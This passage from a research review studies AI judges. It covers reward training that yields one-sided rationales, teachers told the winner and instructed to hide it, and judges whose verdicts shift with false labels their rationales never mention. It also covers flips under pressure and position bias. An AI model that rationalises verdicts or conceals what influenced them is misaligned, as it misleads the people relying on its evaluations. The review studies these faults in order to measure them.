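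The reward makes no deduction for effort, so it's harder to explain why training would discourage checking. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) identifies one hidden reason in the usual GRPO formula, which divides each output's contribution by its length. An advantage of +0.58 is therefore worth about 0.006 per token in a 100-token judgment and 0.0014 in a 400-token one. This favours shorter outputs among the correct ones. A reason about one answer is usually shorter than a comparison of two, so the formula might favour it.

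Two findings count against this explanation. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length effect isn't very significant in GRPO, because the updates from right and wrong outputs generally balance. And the judges that Chen, Hu and colleagues trained wrote more as training went on, although their reward depended on the scores they gave and their format, not on the quality of their reasoning. Adding a small bonus for longer reasoning lowered the larger judge's F1 score from 75.05 to 71.34. Longer reasoning isn't necessarily more comparative, so these judges may still have become one-sided, even though they didn't save effort by writing less. The weak link between verdicts and reasons is well supported, but the role of effort in producing one-sided reasons remains untested.

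### Does conceding a point endanger the verdict?

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. If a judge leaning towards A writes "B explains the steps more clearly", that sentence may make a verdict for B more likely. Suppose it lowers the chance of choosing A from 90% to 85%. This concession lowers expected reward by 0.05 when A is the right winner and raises it by the same amount when A is the wrong one. A judge that usually leans the right way would therefore lose more reward than it gained by conceding points, so training would make such concessions rarer.

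Nobody has measured whether rewarding only the verdict makes a judge's reasons one-sided during training, and the available evidence is indirect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, its verdicts stopped matching those reasons. Evidently a model doesn't keep its reasons and verdicts consistent without being trained to, and rewarding correct verdicts may encourage reasons that reliably lead to them.

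Some reward designs would add to this pressure. In *JudgeLRM*, the judge scores both answers out of 10. It earns an extra 0.2 if it picks the right winner and its two scores are at least as far apart as the reference scores. This rewards the judge for playing down the loser's merits, although a larger bonus for matching the reference scores discourages this.

The danger of conceding points also explains only part of what happened. It would explain why a judge stops mentioning the loser's strengths, but the trained judge in the video-game example dropped one of the loser's weaknesses, B's lack of a section on the character's abilities, even though that weakness supported the verdict.

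### Do surface cues make the other answer unnecessary?

An evaluator can often pick the winner by reading only one answer, and this is even easier if some feature of a single answer predicts the labels.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, found an extreme case in EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people choose between two AI-written descriptions of the emotion in a video. They gave a simple statistical model only the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of the systems that wrote them. It achieved a weighted F1 score of 65.8 out of 100, compared with 66.8 for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the descriptions, video frames and sound.

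The judges didn't see the systems' names, but a classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases could tell which of seven systems had written a description 99.5% of the time. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. A judge that recognised the most successful system's style could therefore pick its description without reading the other and be right nearly four times in five, and an honest account of that decision would be one-sided because the judge had considered only one description.

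Trained judges followed this cue. In 552 pairs where the human had chosen the description from the system that usually did worse, trained judges still chose the usual winner's description 63–80% of the time. But a model that had never trained on these labels did so 64% of the time, so part of the tendency existed before this training.

Surface cues can therefore replace comparison on this dataset. The evidence on HelpSteer3 is only suggestive. Style-only reasons became more common under outcome-only training, which is consistent with growing reliance on such cues. But surface cues don't necessarily produce one-sided reasons, since "A is longer than B" uses a surface cue and still compares the two responses. No experiment has yet varied the cues and counted the resulting one-sided reasons.

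### When the writer already knows the winner

Many AI judges learn to write rationales by imitating examples before reinforcement learning begins. Those examples often come from a larger model, called the teacher, and some developers tell the teacher which answer won.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this preference anchoring in *RationalRewards*. To train a judge of AI-generated images, they started with about 80,000 human preferences without reasons. They gave a teacher model the two images, the user's request and the line "Hint: human preference is", followed by the label. For each of four aspects, such as faithfulness to the text, the teacher wrote a justification, two scores and a winner. The teacher then had to work out the label from the rationale, without the hint. About 72% of rationales passed this check. They trained a smaller student model on these to write a rationale and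 verdict without a hint.

*GRAM-R²* (2025) uses a separate "preference-proving model" to write a justification for any label it receives. *Minerva* (2026), which trains models to analyse cyber threats, applies a similar practice outside judging. Its prompt gives a model the correct answer and forbids it to mention or imply that it was given the answer. The resulting text reads as if the model had worked out the answer itself.

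There is a serious argument for telling the teacher which image people preferred. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model Wang, Wei and colleagues tested, disagreed with people on roughly 30% of image pairs in some tests. A teacher without the label will write many persuasive defences of the wrong image, and a student will learn from them. Knowing the label turns an open-ended evaluation into what the team calls "focused justification", in which the teacher looks for the difference that people noticed. The team compares this to human experts, who often set out their evidence after forming a first impression.

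The accuracy figures support the method. The student scored 80.1% on an image-editing test, compared with 62.8% for a student trained on the same amount of the teacher's output without preference anchoring. But anchoring also passed on the human labels, and the second step removed more than a quarter of the rationales, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from focused explanations and how much from better labels and filtering.

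That filter wouldn't remove one-sided rationales either. A rationale that only praises image A makes it very easy to guess that people preferred A, while a fair account of both images might leave the label in doubt. The *RationalRewards* template probably protects against one-sided praise by requiring a score for each image on every aspect.

Another common method, rejection sampling, hides the label from the writer but uses it to choose which rationales to keep. Yang and colleagues had a model write up to four rationales with verdicts for each pair in each order, and kept the first whose verdict matched the label. This removes wrong verdicts, but a bad rationale still passes if its verdict is right. A model that guessed at random would match the label at least once in four tries 94% of the time, and the rationale for that guess would enter the training set as a good example.

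The judge trained on 2,633 of these rationales did worse than a version trained to answer directly. On 310 pairs of similar length, it scored 58.9 against 65.0, but the 95% intervals overlap (53.3 to 64.7 and 59.4 to 70.3), so that difference could be chance. On all 1,625 pairs, it scored 59.7 against 67.0, and the intervals don't overlap.

The rationale-first judge's errors suggest that its lower overall score isn't simply the result of bad habits learned from the rationales. On the 552 pairs where the usual winner lost, it scored 41.5 and the direct judge scored 27.4. It relied less on the systems' reputations, even though relying on them raises scores on this dataset. The audit shows that adding rationales selected this way can lower a judge's score, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure one-sidedness, so we don't know whether the rationales were one-sided.

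Knowing the winner could plausibly produce one-sided reasons in judges that learn by imitation. But it can't explain the jump that Wang and colleagues found, because their two judges started from the same model and differed only in their reward.

### Telling the causes apart

The most useful control would be a judge trained with the same method but with rewards assigned by coin toss. If single-sided praise still rose, the training method would be the cause, rather than anything the labels reward. The experiment would need several runs, since random drift should take different runs in different directions.

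A team could test whether surface cues cause one-sided reasons by ranking ten answers to each request and pairing each answer with those ranked directly above and below it. Eight of the ten would then win once and lose once, so recognising a good answer would be little help in predicting whether it won. If one-sided praise grew as fast on these pairs as on ordinary ones, cues within single answers would be an unlikely cause of it.

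| Candidate cause | Evidence so far | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reward for good and bad reasons | Shown, but explains only why bad reasons go unpunished | None needed |
| Common styles reinforcing themselves | Shown in other tasks, untested in judges | Assign rewards by coin toss over several runs |
| Cost of checking | Weak link between verdicts and reasons shown; role of cost untested | Fix the length of the rationale and stop dividing by length |
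| Danger of conceding points | Untested | Make the judge give its verdict first, so that its reasons can't change it |
| Surface cues in one answer | Shown to predict labels in one dataset; effect on reasons untested | Pair neighbours in a ranked list |
| Teacher told the winner | Suggested by how the examples are made; effect on one-sidedness untested | Have one teacher write with and without the hint, keep only right verdicts from both, and train a student on each set |

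## Does an AI judge decide before it writes its reasons?

In their February preprint, Wang and colleagues described a judge that often picks the winner first and then praises it. That description can mean three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The claim that an AI judge decides first and justifies later can mean three things. It can be about print order, meaning that the verdict appears before the reasons, which anyone can check by reading the output. It can be about early commitment, meaning that the model has settled on a verdict before it writes any reasons, so writing them won't change it. To test this, researchers have to read or alter the model's internal state before the writing starts, or tamper with the reasons and see whether the verdict changes. Or it can be about hidden influence, meaning that something affected the verdict and the rationale leaves it out.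 Researchers can test for this by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, then checking whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions the detail.

None of these implies another. In the basil example, a judge could print "A" immediately, having compared the storage temperatures while reading, and then report that comparison accurately. A judge that writes three careful sentences before "A" may have been certain to choose A from the start. A judge could also stay undecided until its last sentence, choose A because a note says an expert wrote it, and never mention the note.

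Since their judge listed its reasons first, the remark by Wang and colleagues has to be about early commitment or hidden influence.

### When the verdict comes first on the page

A language model can't change a word it has already written, so reasons that follow a verdict can't have produced it, though they can still lead the model to a different final verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) told five small AI judges to answer with a single character, then let them keep writing. Judges that opened with a verdict usually kept it. Across four judges, the final verdict contradicted the opening one on between 0% and 5.5% of the pairs checked.

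Three Qwen3 judges were told to open with a verdict but failed to do so on 12% to 49% of a set of hard technical pairs. To look for early commitment in these cases, Villuri and colleagues checked which of the two verdict symbols the model rated as the likelier first word, even though it was about to write something else. In 827 of 924 cases, the likelier symbol was the one for whichever answer came first, in both orders. After the judges had written their reasons, their verdicts followed position in only 439.

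On these pairs, the first-word reading contained almost no information about the answers' content, and writing often changed the result. This is weak evidence against the idea that a judge always has a verdict ready before it writes. A preference could exist inside the model without affecting the odds of two symbols it wasn't about to write, and the judges were close to guessing on these pairs.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

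As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as the answer the model will give. If a probe works on activations recorded before the model has written any reasoning, the answer was already predictable at that point.

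Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on question answering, not judging. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and recorded the activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step". Using 500 questions per task, they averaged the activations that came before a final "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

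*w* = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For each new question, they measured how closely the activations pointed in the direction *w*. They scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results for one model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, were as follows:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe |
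|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe performed worst on the tasks where reasoning helped most. On logical deduction, its AUC was only 0.69 to 0.78 for the other four models, which suggests that they worked out much of the answer while writing.

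Prediction alone doesn't show that a model has settled anything. The activations encode the question, and the question may reveal which conclusion honest reasoning will reach. Cox and colleagues therefore also tried steering, which means changing the activations while the model writes. At one layer, they added a multiple of *w* to the activations *x* of every later token:

*x*′ = *x* + α*w*

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Pushing the model this way flipped its answers more often than adding random vectors of the same length at right angles to *w*. After some flips, the reasoning contained invented facts. For example, a model pushed towards calling a sentence plausible wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. After other flips, the model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

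A judge that picked a winner and then looked for things to praise in it might produce similar text. But the researchers were still steering the model when it wrote its final answer, so the steering may have caused some flips by biasing that answer directly, without changing any earlier decision. When they repeated the experiment on a model trained to reason at length, they could partly predict its answers but could rarely change them.

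An answer can also be predictable and still open to change. Cox and colleagues found that the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach an answer. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake implying the opposite answer changed more than half of every model's answers on anachronisms, where the probe predicted answers almost perfectly.

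*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports a similar combination in LLaDA, a model that fills in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. When checking factual claims, LLaDA settled on a verdict within the first few steps, but the verdict still depended strongly on the quality of the justification. When the researchers locked in a wrong verdict and had the model fill in the justification around it, the justification supported the correct answer in 44% of cases.

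### Could the probe be detecting the next name?

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), Han, Kim and Jeon raised another objection to reading decisions from probes. Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. A probe that seems to detect the model's decision may therefore only be detecting the name the model is about to write.

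Han and colleagues also studied question answering. They gave the model Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers, and recorded its activations just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate, at a point where it hadn't yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. The first got 96.6% right, where guessing would get 23.4%. The second got 22.1%, where guessing would get 18.6%. After subtracting the guessing rates, the difference is about 70 percentage points:

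(96.6 − 23.4) − (22.1 − 18.6) = 69.7

The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The accuracy of reading it rose from 18% sixteen tokens before to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

The objection doesn't hold everywhere. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B while it reasoned at length about multiple-choice exam questions. A probe for the final answer was 63 points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, while a probe for the next option mentioned was only 23 points more accurate. The final-answer probe was already 40 points above that baseline before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, this probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was detecting the model's choice, not the correct one.

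The two experiments used different models, tasks, probes and positions in the text, so we can't tell which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues' steering experiment failed its own check, so it can't show whether either signal controls the answer. Their objection applies less to Cox and colleagues' probe, which reads the activations before any reasoning, when the next words are normally not the answer.

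A probe on a one-sided judge would have serious trouble distinguishing the final verdict from the next name the judge will write, because a rationale that only praises the winner usually names the winner first. To separate the two, researchers would need rationales that open with the losing answer.

### Looking inside judges

Experiments on judges' activations have so far tested slightly different questions. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, edited the activations of 41 judges as they produced a verdict. In a typical judge, an edit could flip the verdict starting about 58% of the way through the network's layers, but the verdict became readable only at about 91%. These layers are all steps in computing a single word, so the result doesn't show whether the judge had a verdict before it wrote its reasons.

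Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained probes to predict which answer people preferred, using pairs in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 judges matched people's preferences 46% of the time, while the probes matched them 85% of the time, or 69% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. A judge can therefore contain the information for a right verdict and still give a wrong one, so information that a probe finds in a judge's activations may have played no part in its decision.

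Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (*Will the Judge Flip?*, 2026) used the activations of four AI judges just before the verdict to predict whether it would change if the two answers were swapped. The predictions had AUCs from 0.62 to 0.85. But the judges had already written brief reasoning by then, so this can't show what they had decided before writing.

When a judge writes its reasons first, it may already have decided by the time it writes the verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied judges that decide whether a body of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient, which is a different task from comparing two answers. For one judge, gpt-oss-120b, Xu recorded the probability of the verdict word in 279 responses, all of which put the reasoning first. The median was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. The judge had therefore committed to a verdict before writing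 the verdict word, but these probabilities don't show whether it did so while reading the evidence or as late as its last sentence of reasoning.

Xu also found that judges could write down evidence and then rule against it. Each judge listed the evidence on both sides before giving its verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra chose one side on 27 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, and it had listed evidence for the other side in 18 of those cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in 23 of 33 cases. Listing the evidence on both sides evidently doesn't guarantee that both affect the verdict. However, Xu relied on the dataset's labels, and a judge may sometimes have weighed the opposing evidence and reasonably found it weak.

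### False labels on unchanged answers

Hidden influence is easier to test, because it doesn't require access to the model's activations. Researchers attach a false label to an answer without changing the answer. Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani did this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *The Silent Judge*. Both judges favoured answers labelled with a recent date over those labelled with an old one. They also favoured answers attributed to experts, followed by other humans, language models and unknown sources. Their rationales almost never mentioned the labels.

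Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, education, gender and ethnicity. They used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. The labels might date the first response to 2025 and the second to 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and compared how often the judge picked the first response before and after the swap. A shift of 30 percentage points could mean that the judge picked the first response 65 times out of 100 with the new date and 35 times with the old one.

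| Judge | Label and type of text | Shift in verdicts | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date, explanations | 30 points towards new | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date, explanations | 32 points towards new | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date, stories | 71 points towards new | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education, stories | 74 points towards educated | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity, explanations | 3 points towards white | 46% |

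Swapping the dates changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts on explanations, but none of its rationales mentioned the dates, which is clear evidence of hidden influence. The true number of changed verdicts could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in this measure.

A mention isn't a reliable sign of influence either. Nearly half of Qwen3-235B's rationales for explanations mentioned ethnicity, but its verdicts barely changed. Gender labels had little effect on any judge, and no rationale mentioned them.

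The set-up made omissions more likely. The prompt for explanations told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, so it had little reason to mention a date. The required format also put the choice before a brief reason, so the study shows what judges leave out when they justify a verdict they have already given. Judges that reason first might leave out less. The judges tested were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

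### The same verdict with a different explanation

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked what false labels do to the explanation when the verdict stays the same. Five small open models compared two summaries of a document. The labels indicated whether a language model or an older kind of summarising program had written each one. Most of the tests used two paraphrases by the same language model, so that differences in quality couldn't explain the results. There were five conditions:

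- **Blind:** the judge sees no labels.
- **True:** the labels are correct.
- **Flipped:** the labels are the wrong way round.
- **Placebo:** the summaries have credible-looking badges that give no information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge rules with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and rules again.

To measure what they call explanation drift, Tapwal and colleagues took the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict in the blind and flipped conditions. They turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the distance between the two explanations *x* and *y*:

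δ(*x*, *y*) = (1 − cos(*x*, *y*)) / 2

The cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so drift runs from 0 to 1. Drift averaged about 0.75 to 0.81 across the judges, which Tapwal and colleagues interpret as substantial rewriting.

That figure is hard to trust. Under the formula, a drift of 0.75 means a cosine of −0.5, but two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would normally have a positive cosine, and so a drift below 0.5. When the researchers padded one summary with extra words in another test, the same judges' drift was only 0.14 to 0.18. The labels probably did change the explanations, but we can't tell by how much, because the study doesn't report how much an explanation changes after a trivial edit to the prompt. For three of the five judges, no more than about 10% of explanations leaned the way the label suggested,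 so much of the rewriting may have been incidental.

In the reveal-after condition, judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time once they saw the true labels. The rate was 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference, a protocol that makes the judge record evidence before it states a preference. In most of the tests, the two summaries were paraphrases, which left the judge little except the labels to go on, so the higher rates may not show a lack of commitment to the first verdict.

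### Challenging a verdict

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, questioned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini after they judged 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the original prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When a follow-up message favoured the other answer, 49% of verdicts changed, and 74% changed if the message said outside experts disagreed. Where human preferences were available, 64% of the reversals moved away from them.

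A verdict can therefore be repeatable and still easy to overturn, so repeatability is poor evidence of commitment. In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer the message would favour without regard to the judge's verdict. About 19% of verdicts changed, but the judges were no more likely to end up with the favoured answer than after a neutral request. Reversals away from the favoured answer must therefore have been about as common as reversals towards it. The judges may have been reacting more to being challenged than to the content of the challenge.

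When a judge reversed its verdict, its new reasons overlapped with the old ones by only 23% on average. Dutta and Moharir read this as a sign of rationalisation. But a judge that switched from A to B for a good reason would also give new reasons, because the arguments for B differ from those for A. To interpret the 23%, we would need to know how much two rationales overlap when a judge writes both for the same verdict.

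### How far is "decides first" established?

Hidden influence is well established in pairwise judges, at least when they print the verdict before the reasons, but early commitment is not. The best evidence for early commitment comes from small models answering yes-or-no questions, and even there, misleading reasoning could overturn an answer that a probe had predicted. The probes also did worst on logical deduction, and comparing two long answers may be more like that than like spotting an anachronism.

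None of these experiments used a pairwise judge's activations, recorded after it had read both answers but before it began its rationale, to test whether its verdict was already fixed. A direct test would train a probe on those activations, then steer the judge only while it wrote its rationale, stopping the steering before the verdict. It would also replace the rationale with one arguing for the other answer. Running this test before and after outcome-only training would show whether the training that produced one-sided praise also made the judge decide earlier.

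## What do changes of order reveal about a judge?

Swapping two answers changes only which one comes first, so a judge that decides based on their content should pick the same answer both times. Anyone can run this swap test because it needs no access to a model's activations. Researchers can also vary the order of the judge's output, asking for the verdict before or after the reasons, to see whether the verdict changes.

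### How much of a score survives a swap?

Sun and colleagues showed an untrained Qwen3-8B about 2,000 HelpSteer3 pairs in both orders. In the original order, it picked the right answer on 65.2% of them. It was right in both orders on only 53.6%, and it picked the same answer twice, right or wrong, on 67.9%. If every output named a winner, the rest follows by subtraction:

| Original order | Swapped order | Share of pairs |
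|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 53.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 65.2 − 53.6 = 11.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 67.9 − 53.6 = 14.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 100 − 79.5 = 20.5% |

The judge changed its verdict on 32.1% of pairs when their order was swapped, including more than one in six of the pairs it had judged correctly in the original order. Its accuracy was higher in the swapped order, at 74.1% as calculated from these figures. A score from one order can therefore depend on where the dataset places the winner in each pair.

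A coin toss is right 50% of the time in one order but only 25% of the time in both orders, so the 53.6% is further above chance than it looks.

Zheng and colleagues proposed a simple remedy: ask the judge about each pair in both orders, and call it a tie unless the same answer wins both times. Qwen3-8B would then pick a winner on 67.9% of pairs and be right on 79% of those. The drawback is that the remaining third would count as ties, including some pairs on which the judge had a real but weak preference.

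### Position bias from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues published an early table of position bias in AI judges. To make the test hard, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two replies, which even people sometimes couldn't tell apart. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. Part of Claude-v1's bias came from the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it leaned towards the second answer instead.

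In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 15 judges and over 150,000 judgments. They concluded that position bias isn't due to chance and that it varies considerably between judges and tasks. The bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers and only weakly on the length of the texts.

The best recent models change their verdicts much less often. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested judges in March and April 2026 on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human preferences, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The table gives the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the answers were swapped, for five of the 17 judges given this test.

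| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Norman and colleagues turned the models' built-in reasoning off or nearly off, so some of these judges might do better in normal use. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) let their models reason briefly, and the newer GPT-6 Astra reversed its choice on 90 of 4,497 pairs (2.0%) from RM-Bench, a test that presents the same content in different writing styles.

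Other tasks still produce many reversals. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers that contained advertising. Swapping the order of the answers caused errors in 31.4% of decisions on average, and in 24.4% for the steadiest judge. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare AI-written summaries of 200 science articles, after making the models revise the summaries to similar lengths. When the judges had to name a winner, they reversed themselves on 24% to 53% of pairs.

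The same small bias can produce a very low or very high flip rate, depending on which pairs are tested. In the earlier example of answers worth 1 to 10, without ties, suppose a judge compares answers perfectly except that it adds 1.5 points to whichever comes first. It reverses itself only on pairs that differ by 1 point, which are 20% of all pairs. If a test set contains no pairs that close, the same judge never reverses itself. A low flip rate therefore doesn't show that a judge is unbiased. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) adds that the pairs behind most inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for ranking models, since close pairs provide little information about which model is better overall.

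### What a failed swap shows

A judge can also change its verdict by chance. Suppose that it picks answer A with probability *p* whichever order it sees, and that the two attempts are independent. It then reverses itself with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.95, this comes to 9.5%, so chance alone could produce a flip rate like GPT-5.4's. But the formula never exceeds 50%, which it reaches when *p* is one half. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, applied this limit to judges from four families of open models. The judges reversed themselves on 55.4% of pairs overall, and the Gemma judge did so on 78.8%. Random variation of this kind can't explain such rates, so the order must have affected the verdicts.

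If a judge reverses itself on fewer than 50% of pairs after a swap, researchers have to repeat the same prompt to see how many of the reversals could be chance. Norman and colleagues did this at least three times per pair. Qwen3 8B's repeatability on MT-Bench was 0.992, where 1 is perfect, yet it reversed itself on 18.9% of the pairs after a swap, so very little of that can be chance. In other cases, chance could explain most of the changes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested three commercial models on multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. For two of them, reordering the options changed answers about as often as asking again in the same order.

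Once chance is ruled out, a reversal shows that the verdict didn't rest on the content alone, because the content was the same both times. Zarei and colleagues demonstrated this by moving the source article within the prompt, which has no bearing on which summary is better. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52.3% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1.0%. When the article came after the summaries, the figures were 7.2% and 25.5%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article.

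The position that AI judges favour therefore varies. The judges of 2023 mostly preferred the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed bias on 908 pairs, choosing the second position both times on 794 of them and the first position both times on one.

A reversal doesn't show that the judge ignored the content. The judge with the 1.5-point bonus reads both answers perfectly and still fails on close pairs. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't find a difference in quality but have to name a winner. Their evidence is mixed, because the pairs on which judges reversed themselves were hardly more alike in wording or structure than the rest. However, two summaries can differ in wording and still be equally good.

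The effect of an answer's position can depend on what the answer contains, so identical answers are a poor test for order effects. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), the judges tested with identical plain answers called every pair a tie, but order affected their verdicts when only one answer displayed citations.

### What a passed swap leaves open

The swap test works well for catching a judge that reads only one position. The judge described earlier, which picked A whenever A was worth 6 or more without reading B, got 78% of pairs right. If that judge always reads whichever answer comes first, swapping the order changes its choice whenever both answers are worth 6 or more, or both are worth less than 6. It is right in both orders on only 25 of 45 pairs, or 56%.

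But a judge can pass every swap without comparing what the answers say. One that always picks the longer answer is consistent, because swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the summaries' lengths, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Some of those wins may have been fair, since a longer summary can hold more information, but a swap test can't show which. A judge that recognises a successful system's style, like those trained on the emotion descriptions, could also pass.

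Judges can also stay consistent when the order changes by declaring ties. Zarei and colleagues had judges compare summaries on four criteria, writing an analysis before deciding and declaring a tie if they wished. The two orders produced 44% to 65% less disagreement than when judges had neither the analysis nor the tie option. Much of the new consistency came from ties. The judges declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both on 9% to 29%. The ties may have been deserved, but the study had no human judgments to check them against.

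A judge can also pick the wrong answer in both orders. After Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with their method, it picked the same answer in both orders on 81.4% of pairs and the right answer in both orders on 62.9%. Both figures had risen, but the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders had also risen, from 14.3% to 18.5%. That increase accounts for about a third of the gain in consistency.

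### Verdict first or reasons first

Reasons written after a verdict can't have shaped it, so the order of a judge's output could matter as much as the order of the answers. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) tested this in *LLM as a Scorer*, using single scores rather than pairs. They had four OpenAI models rate 25 sets of AI-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). An early version of GPT-4 averaged 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. With no reasons, it averaged 3.13, so adding reasons after the score made almost no difference.

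A later version of GPT-4 showed no such gap, with mean scores of 7.54 when it wrote its reasons first and 7.69 when it gave the score first. The experiment shows that writing the reasons first changed the early model's scores, but not that it improved them, because the study did not compare the scores with human ones.

In later tests on pairs of answers, judges were often less accurate when they explained their reasons before giving a verdict. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts given straight away with verdicts given after an explanation. On 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't do what the user asked, explaining first lowered accuracy for four of six judges. GPT-4o fell from 85.9% to 83.1%, and GPT-4o-mini from 68.0% to 63.0%. On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, explaining first lowered accuracy for three of four judges,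 though by no more than two points.

Writing an analysis before the verdict sometimes makes the verdict less dependent on position, as it did for the small judges that Villuri and colleagues tested. Zarei and colleagues got mixed results when they added a written analysis without allowing ties. Reversals became rarer in five of eight combinations of judge and layout and more common in the other three. With the article last, GPT-5-mini's reversal rate fell from 49.9% to 34.5%, while GPT-OSS-120b's rose from 34.1% to 39.2%.

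The difference between those two judges may come from how much they reason before writing any visible text. Zarei and colleagues set GPT-5-mini to reason as little as possible, whereas GPT-OSS-120b reasoned at medium effort. A written analysis might mostly help a judge that hasn't yet reasoned about the pair. Two models are too few to establish that, and they differ in other ways.

A model that reasons out of sight may have reasoned before reaching its verdict, even if it prints the verdict first. Li and colleagues tested judges that gave only a verdict and probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, which could reason beforehand, got 93.1% of JudgeBench pairs right, while JEV, a commercial judge that generates no text, got 78.6%. On the easier RewardBench, both scored 92.5%. JEV kept up where reading the answers was enough to judge them, but fell behind where it had to work something out, as in code, mathematics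 and logic puzzles. This fits the results of Jayarao and colleagues, whose small judge gained from reasoning mainly on hard pairs. For judges like these, whether they reason at all probably matters more than where the verdict appears in the output.

Asking a judge for its reasons first also has a practical drawback, because a long explanation can reach the reply's length limit before the judge gives its verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), software failed to read about 24% of free-form judgments. A fixed format with separate fields for the explanation and the verdict, in that order, cut this to almost zero.

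### Two answers together or one at a time

Scoring each answer separately removes the order of the answers altogether. Jeong and colleagues argue that it also protects against superficial preferences. In their analogy, an interviewer who sees two candidates side by side may choose the more fluent speaker and overlook the other's stronger technical skills. They compared the two methods on the adversarial pairs and on ordinary ones, with these accuracies:

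| Judge | Adversarial, separate | Adversarial, together | Ordinary, separate | Ordinary, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
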